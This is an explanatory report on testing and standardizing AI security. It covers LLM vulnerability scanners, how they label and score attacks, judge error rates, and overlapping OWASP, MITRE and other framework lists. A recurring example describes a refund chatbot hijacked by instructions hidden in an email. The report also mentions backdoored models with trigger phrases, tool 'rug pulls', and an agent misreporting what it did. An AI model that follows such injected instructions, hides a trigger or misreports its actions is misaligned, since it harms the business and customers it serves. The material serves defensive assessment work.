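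The shop can make up for some of this by attaching the seller's published answers to the contract and having the seller promise that they are true of the version the shop is buying. A false answer would then be a breach of contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends putting audit requirements for vendors into contracts. Under the guidelines, auditors also confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits and check whether it has its own systems tested for prompt injection.

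The Cloud Security Alliance plans to add more testing to the scheme. An annex on catastrophic risks will cover limits on an agent's autonomy, its use of tools and ways to contain it. Security Boulevard says the second phase will produce criteria for judging whether controls withstand attempts to break them. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this phase is scheduled for October to December 2026, followed by pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and public registry entries in the second half.

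## Testing tools that report results by OWASP and ATLAS category

Sellers and buyers can test a chatbot without waiting for the Cloud Security Alliance's new criteria. Free tools already send hundreds of attack prompts to an AI system, count how many succeed, and in some cases sort the results by OWASP or MITRE category. The resulting report is usually better evidence than a questionnaire because it records actual attacks on the product. But it is easy to misread, because a clean result for "excessive agency" may come from only a few prompts or from a test that has little to do with that category.

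### How an automated test works

The tool garak, a typical example, has more than 190 "probes", according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Each probe sends prompts designed to provoke a particular kind of failure. The target can be a language model on its own or a complete application with its own tools and filters. A "detector" (called a scorer, an evaluator or a judge in other tools) checks each response for the failure, and the program then totals the results.

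Tools differ mainly in where the prompts come from and how the judge works. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes static attacks, which come from a fixed list, from attacks that a second language model writes during the test. The judge can be a simple program that searches the reply for certain words, or a language model instructed to grade the reply.

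A static test of the shop's refund chatbot might send 50 prewritten emails with hidden refund instructions. An attacking model could instead read the chatbot's refusal and try a different story. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* describes one such attacker, which has up to ten turns to get the target to comply, for instance by giving it a persona or presenting the request as hypothetical.

A label ties each test to a framework. Developers usually attach the label when they write the test, so a pass under "prompt injection" means that the target withstood the attacks the developers gave that label.

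### Which labels each tool reports

| Tool | Owner | Framework labels | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA, with outside contributors | OWASP's LLM list, the EU AI Act and two catalogues of weaknesses, but not ATLAS | Tags in each probe's code |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI announced its purchase in March 2026 | OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and others | A preset group of tests for each entry |
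| Giskard | The company Giskard | OWASP's entry on prompt injection | The component that generates the test |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | None in the built-in scenarios | Results grouped by technique, dataset or type of harm |

OpenAI (2026) made its purchase of Promptfoo subject to the usual closing conditions, and its *Red teaming* documentation now directs developers to the tool. NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell AI models or services, so they have an interest in how such products score. But the code of all four tools is public, so outsiders can inspect the prompts and the judges' instructions.

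Labeling a test takes some judgment. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a garak test that tries to make a model output the signature of a file used to check antivirus software. The test has two tags, one for information leaks and one for adversarial examples.

Promptfoo can count one group of tests toward several categories. Its *OWASP LLM Top 10* uses the "overreliance" test, which checks whether a model accepts a user's false assumptions, for data poisoning, excessive agency and misinformation. A chatbot that did well on that test would improve its results in all three categories.

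Some of the ATLAS labels are odder. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* files requests for help with illegal drugs under Resource Development, the tactic in which attackers acquire what they need for an attack. A chatbot that explains how to make a drug has a problem, but this is little evidence that someone can attack the shop. Promptfoo has tests for 15 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The page marks AI Model Access as a gap but later describes one configuration as testing a system against "all MITRE ATLAS tactics".

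What a label means also depends on the framework's edition. Promptfoo's documentation follows OWASP's 2025 list, where entry 3 is the supply chain, but in the 2026 list it is excessive agency. A buyer who compared an old result for "LLM03" with the new list could mistake a supply chain test for a test of the chatbot's permissions. Giskard avoids this by including the year in its tag, while Promptfoo's short codes omit it.

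Promptfoo also lets users choose which frameworks appear in the report. This is convenient for a company with only one customer questionnaire to answer, but it means a buyer can't conclude anything from a framework's absence.

### Coverage, success rate and severity

Suppose a scan of the refund chatbot tests for nine of OWASP's ten entries, and 3 of 450 attacks succeed. Coverage, the share of entries with at least one test, is 90%, and the attack success rate is 0.7%. Neither number measures the severity of the three successful attacks, which could have produced rude jokes or refunds of $4,000 each.

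Even the coverage figure can be wrong if nobody checks how many tests ran. Giskard divides a scan's tests among its generators at random, so a small scan can leave some generators with none. A category with no tests then "looks identical to a passing one". If seven generators were equally likely to receive each of ten tests, the prompt injection generator would receive none about 21% of the time ((6/7)^10).

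A success rate for the whole scan can also hide a weak category. If the 450 attacks included only five malicious emails and all three successes were among them, the chatbot failed 60% of the tests that mattered most to the shop. Adding 1,000 easy questions about illegal drugs would reduce the overall rate to 0.2% without making the chatbot any safer.

An attack tool often has no information about what the target system can do, so it can't reliably rate the severity of a successful attack. PyRIT doesn't provide severity ratings, so DefectDojo, a program that collects findings from many security tools, assigns them. According to DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, it rates every successful attack "High" and every undetermined one "Low". This is sensible, since the only alternative would be to grade the wording of the tester's objective. But an attack that produces a rude joke gets the same "High" rating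 as one that steals a refund, so someone has to read the findings to tell them apart. DefectDojo also leaves out failed attacks, so its count of findings can't be converted into a success rate.

A scan can be wrong about whether harm occurred. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT can score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall but does not by itself observe whether the agent called the tool. If the refund chatbot writes "I have refunded $400" but the payment system rejects the request, the scan may record a successful attack. It can also miss a refund that the chatbot issued while telling the customer it had refused. The shop should therefore compare the scan results with the payment log.

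### The arithmetic of attempts

Even if every test attack in a category fails, the true success rate could still be substantial. The permit agency would need 300 attacks, all failing, to be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If it ran 50 attacks and all failed, it could rule out only rates above about 5.8% at the same confidence level (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05).

Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). If each attempt has a 5.8% chance, which finding no successes in 50 attacks does not rule out, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%.

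Published results are often based on even fewer attempts. AVID (2026) lists a garak test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 32 of 32 attempts and scored "100.0". By the same calculation, the true attack success rate could be as high as 9%. Most of the built-in tests in Microsoft's *Scenarios* take at most four objectives from each dataset by default. If four attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%. PyRIT can try several techniques on each objective, which adds attempts but not objectives.

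The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Garak collects five responses to each prompt by default, so a row showing 840/840 would come from 168 prompts. If 840 independent attacks all failed, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. But a model may respond to the same prompt similarly each time, and if its five responses always agreed, the bound would be about 1.8%.

The attacker's chances depend on the same assumption. Suppose one of a hundred wordings always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 1%, and an attacker who tries all hundred will succeed, but repeating the same one won't improve the odds.

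These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Giskard notes that passing a fixed test set shows that the agent can handle a known collection of prompts. A real attacker can see which messages fail and write new ones, so fixed test sets overstate resistance to attackers who adapt.

### When the judge is wrong

Early versions of PyRIT checked responses for particular text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains why Microsoft's AI Red Team switched to language models as judges, and how those judges flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content that came with polite wording and disclaimers. The team then had people grade several hundred responses and compared the judges' grades with theirs.

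Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* lists results for the five best scorer configurations, which agreed with people on 74% to 83% of responses. The top configuration checks only whether the model refused, so it counts any other answer as a successful attack, even a useless one. It caught 96% of real successes, but 24% of the successes it reported were false. Another configuration checks whether the response met the attacker's objective. Only 13% of the successes it reported were false, but it missed 45% of the real ones.

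These errors matter more when successful attacks are rare. Microsoft's figures imply that almost half of the responses in its dataset were real successes, and that the refusal-based judge wrongly flagged about 28% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with about 8% for the objective-based judge. Suppose that 5 of 100 attacks on the refund chatbot succeed and the error rates stay the same. The refusal-based judge would report about 32 successes, and the objective-based judge about 10, fewer than 3 of which would be real. A company testing a fairly secure chatbot would therefore find that most of the reported successes it investigated were false alarms.

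The errors can be larger with attacks designed to distort a model's output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. People graded 6,642 of the responses that one automated judge had labelled harmful. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the instructions to work. Across the study's tests, LLM judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

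The selection excluded responses that the first judge considered safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify, so the result does not mean that half the verdicts in an ordinary scan are wrong. The study is more informative about attacks that make many attempts. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to report a false success, which can make the attack look more effective than it is. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 100 attempts against a perfectly secure system produce at least one reported success 63% of the time.

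garak's developers also publish quality scores for their detectors in *Detector Quality Metrics*, which grades them by F1 score. This score combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the detector finds. Scores above 0.8 count as "excellent". One of Microsoft's judges has an F1 score of 0.82 although 30% of the successes it reports are false, so users still need to read the responses even when a detector is graded excellent. Some of garak's detectors have no score yet.

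### Different scanners on the same models

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran four scanners (garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval) against the same four language models. The table shows the success rates they reported for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions.

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
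| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

A seller of a product based on GPT-4o could have reported an attack success rate of 8% or 55%, depending on the scanner. The scanners also disagreed on which model was weaker, with Command R doing worse than Mistral Small in three of the scans but much better in PyRIT's. Both the scanners and the models have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement still apply.

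One reason is that the scanners used different prompts, and another is that their judges made mistakes, which the researchers found by checking more than a thousand responses by hand. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was garak's, at 37%. One word-matching judge treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used the word while agreeing to produce unethical content. A language-model judge identified harmful information in a response but marked the response as safe because another part of it was a refusal.

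Scanners can also define success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Security researchers therefore make a mistake when they compare the success rate of single attempts with the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first figure is 1%, and with 50 independent attempts per request the second is about 39%.

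Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* similarly warns users that success rates depend on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge. A buyer comparing two chatbots should therefore run the same test on both with the same judge, rather than rely on each seller's own scan. The judge may still misread one chatbot's style of answering more often than the other's, so someone should check a sample of responses from each.

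### What a prompt-based scan cannot test

A scanner that tests a system only by prompting it can find only weaknesses that affect the system's responses. Some framework entries concern parts of the system that may never be visible in a conversation.

One of them is supply chain compromise, which Promptfoo helps with in two ways. Its users can repeat the same attacks on each new version of a model and look for changes in behavior. A changed response may be a sign of tampering, but it may also come from an ordinary update. Users can also run a separate program, ModelAudit, that inspects model files for malicious code. This is a real supply chain check, but it isn't a prompt test, and the shop couldn't use it on a model that it rents over the internet and never downloads.

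Promptfoo acknowledges that it can't directly prevent the poisoning of training data, so it looks for possible effects instead. Its preset for this entry tests for harmful content, overreliance and hallucination (inventing false information). The results are weak evidence of whether a model was poisoned. Unpoisoned models also hallucinate, and a poisoned model could pass if it was trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which the scan would almost certainly never use.

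Tests that send messages to a chatbot are even less able to show whether stored files could be stolen, because an intruder who copies the shop's customer database or a model's weights from a server doesn't need to use the chatbot. The Exfiltration tests in Promptfoo's ATLAS preset check whether personal data, hidden instructions and other secrets can be extracted through the model. A chatbot could pass them all even if an old employee account still had access to the server.

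Permissions are a partial exception, because a prompt can sometimes cause an agent to use a tool it should not have. But a scan would miss the shop's old refund tool if no test prompt triggered it. An engineer could find it by reading the chatbot's list of tools. Reports would be more accurate if they showed "not tested by prompts" instead of a pass rate for these categories.

### Why labels are still useful

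The best argument for labels is that they make a long list of failures manageable. In one of Giskard's examples, a scan produces 47 failures, and grouping them shows that most are prompt injections. The developers can then add one defense instead of handling each failure separately.

Labels also help a company send each problem to the people who can fix it. At the shop, an engineer would handle emails that trigger refunds, while a lawyer might be better placed to decide what the chatbot may say about customers' legal rights. Giskard gives unauthorized advice its own label because an accurate answer can still create a liability. DefectDojo shows the type of harm as a tag on each PyRIT finding, so a team can filter out the findings that concern other people. Web scanners use similar tags, and ZAP's *Alert Tags* include both the older OWASP Top 10 and PCI DSS.

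Shared names are also useful between companies. If a seller reports "indirect prompt injection" and the buyer's tester finds the same problem, both can look up the same entry and its recommended safeguards. Pass rates need more careful comparison. Giskard considers them comparable between scans only if the user replays a saved set of tests with the same random seed, and it advises users to read the failures instead of following the trend. It also states that its scan is not an audit or a compliance certificate.

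Labels are therefore more reliable for sorting failed tests than for certifying success. A team that receives a mislabeled failure can read the conversation and forward it to the right team. A mislabeled pass is harder to notice because few people read the conversations from tests the system passed.

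## The growth of overlapping AI security lists and attempts to merge them

The labels in a test report come from a growing number of frameworks. The table below lists fourteen that organizations had published or proposed by October 2026, excluding laws, management standards and the AI Controls Matrix. At least half first appeared in 2025 or 2026, and six come from OWASP.

| Publisher | List or guide | First appeared | Subject |
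|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2023 | Weaknesses in software built on language models |
| OWASP | Machine Learning Security Top 10 | 2023, still a draft | Risks to machine learning in general |
| OWASP | AI Exchange | About 2023 | Threats and controls for all kinds of AI |
| OWASP | MCP Top 10 | 2025, still in beta | Risks in the connections between models and tools |
| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Risks of AI agents |
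| OWASP | GenAI Data Security Risks and Mitigations | March 2026 | Data in generative AI systems |
| MITRE | ATLAS | 2021 | Attackers' goals and methods |
| Google | Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | 2023 | Principles for building and running AI securely |
| NIST | Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | The AI Risk Management Framework applied to generative AI |
| NIST | Control overlays for AI | Proposed August 2025 | Existing security controls adapted to AI |
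| Coalition for Secure AI | Risk Map | After July 2024 | Risks, controls and who is responsible for them |
| Cloud Security Alliance | MAESTRO | February 2025 | A method for finding threats to agents |
| Cisco | Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | December 2025 | Attacks and harmful content in one scheme |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | International guidance on attacks specific to AI |

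The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, *MCP-38*, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that began in July 2024. Its founding sponsors include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and Google (TechTarget, *What is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*).

OWASP has published three editions of its LLM list. According to an anonymous reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and left only three of the 2023 categories unchanged. The 2026 edition, which OWASP dates August 3, kept all ten categories and renamed one, but moved eight to new positions. The year in a list's title may not be the year it was released. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released the agentic list on December 10, 2025, but labeled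 it 2026.

One product can easily fall under several OWASP lists. Invicti explains that the LLM list is for models that serve as a component of an application, and the agentic list is for models that act. The shop's refund chatbot is both. The data security list also applies because the chatbot reads customers' orders, and the MCP list applies if it reaches the payment system through MCP. These four lists have 51 entries in total. The data security list has 21 of them, and OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes it as "not a Top 10". Some entries describe nearly the same risk. For example, leaked credentials are the first entry in the MCP list and the second in the data security list.

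### Prompt injection in five lists

| List | Name of the entry | Position | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications (2026) | Prompt Injection | 1st of 10 | Direct and indirect injection, including instructions in images or audio |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent Goal Hijack | 1st of 10 | Manipulation of what an agent is trying to do |
| OWASP, MCP | Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads | 6th of 10 | Any content that reaches the model as text through MCP |
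| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | Unranked | An attacker's technique, with direct and indirect variants |
| Cisco | Direct Prompt Injection | Unranked | Instructions in the user's own prompt |

"Prompt injection" and "goal hijack" differ slightly in meaning. In the shop's case, injection is how the attacker gets in, and the hijack is what happens to the chatbot as a result. An injection that slightly biases a summary might not change an agent's goal. Chang and colleagues build this distinction into Cisco's framework, where "Goal Hijacking" is the attacker's objective and direct prompt injection is one of four techniques for achieving it. The shop's malicious email would need a different entry from direct prompt injection, because its instructions arrive in a document rather than the user's prompt. Two companies could therefore record the same attack under different names, and anyone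 adding up their incident reports would have to notice the overlap.

The difference in rank doesn't show that injection is less serious in systems that use MCP, because a risk can fall in a ranking when the publisher divides it into several entries. Suppose injection of all kinds received 30% of the votes for a list and leaked credentials received 20%. A single entry for injection would rank above leaked credentials, but three entries with 10% each would rank below them. OWASP's MCP list divides injection to some extent. Its third entry, tool poisoning, includes misleading content that an attacker plants in a tool or its output, which is another way to get instructions to the model.

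A risk can keep its name while its definition broadens in later editions of a list. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description of prompt injection was closely tied to jailbreaks. The 2025 edition distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. In 2026 OWASP expanded the description to include injected instructions that persist in a system's memory and affect later sessions. A company that tested its chatbot for "prompt injection" in 2023 may therefore never have tested it for indirect injection, such as instructions hidden in an email.

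The names in the MCP list are not yet final. OWASP calls the sixth entry "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", while Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10* calls it "Intent Flow Subversion". An online guide, *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, gives a largely different set of ten, with tool poisoning first. Several of its entries, such as "covert channel abuse", match phrases in OWASP's introduction to the list but none of OWASP's current entries, so the guide may be based on the introduction or an early draft. Until OWASP publishes a final version, a contract that refers to "MCP01" should also give the entry's full name and date.

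### Why the lists multiply

New technology creates some of the demand. Within about 16 months of MCP's launch, OWASP had drafted its list, CoSAI had published a paper on MCP security, and Shen and colleagues had released a taxonomy of 38 MCP threats.

Shen and colleagues argue that broad categories are of little use when different attacks need different defenses. One example is the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until someone approves it and then changes. They find that it fits several entries in OWASP's agentic list but matches none of them exactly. A company can defend against it by checking that a tool is still the version it approved, which is more specific than advice to beware of malicious tools. They also removed any threat for which they could find no documented attack, in a laboratory or in real use.

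However, a claim that existing lists leave a gap depends on which lists its author examines. The summary table in *MCP-38* includes OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, the NIST framework and MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It omits OWASP's MCP list and ATLAS, probably the two closest rivals. Like Cisco, Shen and colleagues rate their own work as having the fullest coverage.

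Publishers also have reasons to start their own lists, because a new list carries its publisher's name and a correction to someone else's gets little attention. Cisco, which sells AI security products, helped found CoSAI. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* includes developing a taxonomy of AI security risks and controls, but Cisco still published its own. OWASP's lists are free, but its project has sponsors. When OWASP announced the 2026 edition, it also welcomed four new sponsors, including WitnessAI and Evoke Security, and printed endorsements from companies that sell AI security. This shows that a popular list has commercial value for the companies associated with it, but not that sponsors influenced the rankings.

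Formal standards take years to produce, and developers use informal lists in the meantime. An ISO and IEC committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on October 14, 2026. OWASP published all three editions of its LLM list in that time. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree, which also makes a formal standard widely acceptable. By the time the standard came out, developers had built tools and training around OWASP's entries.

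Some of the variety is useful because people need different things from a framework. A developer at the shop needs to know that the refund tool should have few permissions, preferably with an example. An auditor needs a numbered requirement and a description of what counts as evidence. Someone investigating a theft needs to know what attackers usually do next. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* argues on these grounds for using OWASP to identify what can go wrong, ATLAS to understand how attackers operate, and the NIST framework to manage the risks. A single document for all three would be long, and most developers would probably not finish it.

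This defense works well for the differences between OWASP, MITRE and NIST, but less well for OWASP's own lists, since the same developer may need the LLM, agentic and MCP lists for one chatbot. The guide warns that many teams consult only the LLM list because it came first and is the best known. Such a team could still find excessive agency on that list, but it might miss a threat such as an unapproved MCP server that an employee set up for an experiment.

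### What attempts to merge have produced

OWASP's AI Exchange has made the most successful attempt to put shared material into formal standards. The *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Its founder, Rob van der Veer, told OWASP's board that the Exchange had successfully contributed to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the security standard for the EU AI Act (van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*). He has an interest in the project's reputation, but as a co-editor of the EU standard he is in a good position to know.

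ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on each that describes the possible consequences and how to detect and reduce attacks. It has not replaced OWASP's guidance. ISO27001security points out that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks and largely leaves out accidents and design flaws. It would therefore seem not to cover a chatbot that invents a refund policy without being attacked, whereas OWASP's LLM list includes misinformation.

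The European standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It entered its formal enquiry stage on May 7, 2026, more than eight months after the due date. Once finished, it could have a legal role that OWASP's lists lack.

SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025) put the AI Exchange at 200 pages and announced a plan to combine it with SANS's own guidelines in one set of controls. The Exchange has almost doubled in length since then. Its work with ISO probably makes the Exchange and the ISO document more consistent, which helps a company that uses both, but there is now one more document to read.

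Cisco tried to cover the whole field with a single taxonomy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Including harmful content lets an investigator describe in one vocabulary an incident in which an attacker uses a single prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal data. But so far other publishers have kept their own lists. OWASP released its agentic list in the same month as Cisco's taxonomy, and eight months later it mapped its LLM list to nine other frameworks, none of them Cisco's.

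NIST's proposed overlays come closer to avoiding a new vocabulary. An overlay selects controls from an existing catalogue, here SP 800-53, and explains how to apply them in a particular setting. The catalogue already has a control called "least privilege", and an overlay could explain what that means for the refund chatbot's payment login. An auditor who knows the catalogue would not have to learn a new name for the same safeguard. The overlays still add documents, and NIST may find it hard to fit a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email into controls written for conventional software.

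CoSAI's Risk Map is a rare case of one organization handing a list to another. Google donated its risk map to the coalition, according to the anonymous reference page *CoSAI*. CoSAI's *Secure AI Tooling* describes the current version, which assigns risks and controls to the companies that create models and those that use them. Google's broader framework continues under its own name.

A more theoretical proposal is to break all security concepts into basic units. Houmani (2026), in *Atomic Security Concerns*, suggests that authentication, for example, consists of identity and authenticity, while confidentiality consists of secrecy and access. If two frameworks described their controls in such units, a computer could compare them even when the controls had different names. The units would have to be indivisible and, together, sufficient to describe the field's main concepts. Houmani calls the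 work intentionally conceptual, leaves open whether the suggested units are basic, and does not aim to replace existing standards. The proposal would be more convincing if several analysts independently broke the same controls down into the same units.

The publishers have begun to coordinate. On April 21, 2026, OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and two other organizations formed a group called MOSAIC, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). Van der Veer said the group's job was "not to build another framework". Its first tasks include sharing plans and agreeing on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". SANS does not list MITRE among the founding participants. Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry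 Fragmentation* (2026) lists two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, as separate members.

SANS argues that fragmented guidance causes incidents, and cites its own survey, in which 27% of organizations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. But those gaps could exist even if there were only one list. The complaint that conflicting advice slows people down is plausible, though SANS offers no measurement of it.

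MOSAIC's members have continued to publish. CoSAI released a framework for sharing responsibility in May, and OWASP released a maturity framework for agents in June and an Agent Control Standard in September. The growing number of documents would be less of a problem if they used the same terms, and OWASP could start by using one name for each attack across its own lists. For now it is linking the lists instead. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects the 51 entries in four lists to 25 frameworks without replacing any of them.

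## The OWASP crosswalk of 2026 and how mappings go wrong

OWASP's crosswalk is a set of tables that link AI risks to controls in other frameworks. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can look up a risk such as excessive agency and find the parts of that standard that deal with it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also suggests using the crosswalk to find gaps in a company's coverage. This takes more care, because a link shows only that someone saw a connection between a risk and a control, and that connection may be close, partial or mistaken.

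### Who made the crosswalk and how

Emmanuel Guilherme Junior created the crosswalk and leads the project. According to CyberRisk Alliance's speaker profile, *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior*, he is a senior IT auditor at a multinational company and the primary author of OWASP's data security list. That list supplies 21 of the crosswalk's 51 risks. He knows those risks unusually well, but he may read more into his own entries than others would, so outside review of those rows is especially useful.

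Each file in the project covers one risk list and one framework. In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme asks contributors to identify which of the framework's controls address each risk. Contributors fill in a template and propose the change in public. One script checks that the file has the right sections, working links and correct counts. Another converts the text into a JSON file for each risk so that other software can read it. Users can also export reports as spreadsheets or in OSCAL, a NIST format for exchanging information about controls.

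The scripts can find dead links, but the project relies on people to judge whether a control helps against a risk. GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* asks readers to report an inaccurate mapping as they would a security flaw. This is sensible, since a wrong article number could lead a company to prepare for the wrong legal duty.

The crosswalk requires a lot of judgment. Its 51 risks and 25 frameworks create up to 1,275 combinations to consider, and one combination can involve several controls. A specialist who spent 15 minutes on each combination would need about eight working weeks. The project has also grown quickly. In April 2026 it covered 41 risks and 20 frameworks, and in June OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* still gave 41 risks, with 21 frameworks. The ten risks added by September probably come from the MCP list.

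### From a malicious email to an ISO control

The email with white text that makes the shop's chatbot issue a refund falls under "Agent Goal Hijack" in OWASP's agentic list. The table shows how that risk maps to five other frameworks.

| Framework | Entry | Subject | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051 | LLM prompt injection | Explains how attackers deliver the instructions |
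| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern 1.7 | Decommissioning AI systems safely | Helps the shop retire the chatbot |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A.8.2 | Privileged access rights | Restricts what the payment login can do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.5.2 | A process for assessing an AI system's impact | Makes the shop consider who could lose money |
| EU AI Act | Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Suggests that a person should approve large refunds |

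The last four entries come from the April version of the crosswalk's files on agents. Two other guides, *Framework Mapping and Comparison* and AATMF's *Standards & Compliance*, map OWASP's entry on prompt injection to this ATLAS technique.

The link to A.8.2 is the most useful because it leads directly to a change in the system. The crosswalk treats an agent's account as privileged, so an engineer who follows the link would check the payment login and remove permissions it doesn't need. The link to Article 14 points to good advice, although the article probably doesn't apply to a refund chatbot.

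The NIST link is much weaker. The crosswalk maps a company's policy on how much an agent may do by itself to Govern 1.7, which is about phasing out AI systems. The two subjects overlap if the policy covers when to switch an agent off, but Govern 1.7 has no guidance on questions such as how large a refund an agent should be able to issue.

### Saying how two entries are related

A bare link doesn't distinguish the good match in that table from the poor one. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for making mappings more informative. The method applies to mappings that people submit to NIST, but anyone can use it.

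Mappers first write down who will use the mapping, why, which types of entry it compares, in which direction, and how complete it will be. They then choose a style. In NIST's vocabulary, a "concept crosswalk" is the least informative style because it records only that two entries are related. A more precise style uses five terms from set theory.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example of A | Example of B |
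|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The content is the same | Automatic refunds may not exceed $40 | Software may not refund more than $40 by itself |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | Limit the refund tool's permissions | Limit every tool's permissions |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Limit every tool's permissions | Limit the refund tool's permissions |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something extra | Cap and log refunds | Log refunds and logins |
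| No relationship | They do not overlap | Cap refunds | Lock the server room |

The mapper must also say whether the comparison is about wording, meaning or results. For example, two NIST frameworks contain nearly the same sentence about managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". A mapper comparing wording would say the sentences only intersect, while one comparing meaning would call them equal if the two words refer to the same people.

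Another style records whether one entry helps to achieve another. A "supports" relation can have one of three labels. "Example of" means there are other ways to reach the goal. A refund cap is an example of limiting fraud, since the shop could also require a person's approval. "Integral to" means the goal is impossible without this part. "Precedes" means this step has to come first. For example, the shop has to list the chatbot's tools before it can remove the unnecessary ones. The same style also has a term for contradictions, "contrary". A company that follows two frameworks needs to know about contradictions between them more than about any match, for example if one required the shop to keep customers' messages for a year and the other required it to delete them after a month.

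### Risks are not controls

The set-theory terms don't suit most of OWASP's crosswalk, because most of it links risks to controls. Prompt injection, for example, isn't a subset of access control, just as an illness isn't a subset of its treatment. The "supports" relation works better if the mapper first restates the risk as a goal, such as "prevent emails from triggering fraudulent refunds". Restricting the payment login supports that goal and is an example of how to reach it.

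Without this step, a reader who sees that A.8.2 is relevant to goal hijack can easily conclude that having A.8.2 in place deals with it. Access restrictions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't stop the hijack. If the agent's login has permission to issue $40 refunds, the hijacked agent can still issue improper refunds of $40 each.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, labels one of its mappings more carefully. The mapping links controls for generative AI to rules that detect attacks, and FINOS describes it as "one-way and lossy" because a rule is close to the purpose of a control but not equivalent to it.

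### Why mappers use a hub

Mapping 25 frameworks directly to one another would take 300 tables (25 × 24 ÷ 2). Mapping each framework to one common reference, or hub, takes only 25, and when a framework changes, a mapper revises one table instead of 24. NIST runs such a hub, the National Online Informative References Program, which collects specialists' mappings in one place. OWASP's crosswalk can also serve as a hub, with its risks as the common reference.

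The disadvantage is that connections through a hub may not be real. Suppose three frameworks contain these controls:

- A: cap refunds, restrict the payment login
- B: restrict the payment login, log refunds
- C: log refunds, back up order data

Suppose A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. If B is the hub, a program that follows the links will report that A corresponds to C. An organization that has met all of A could then believe it has partly met C.

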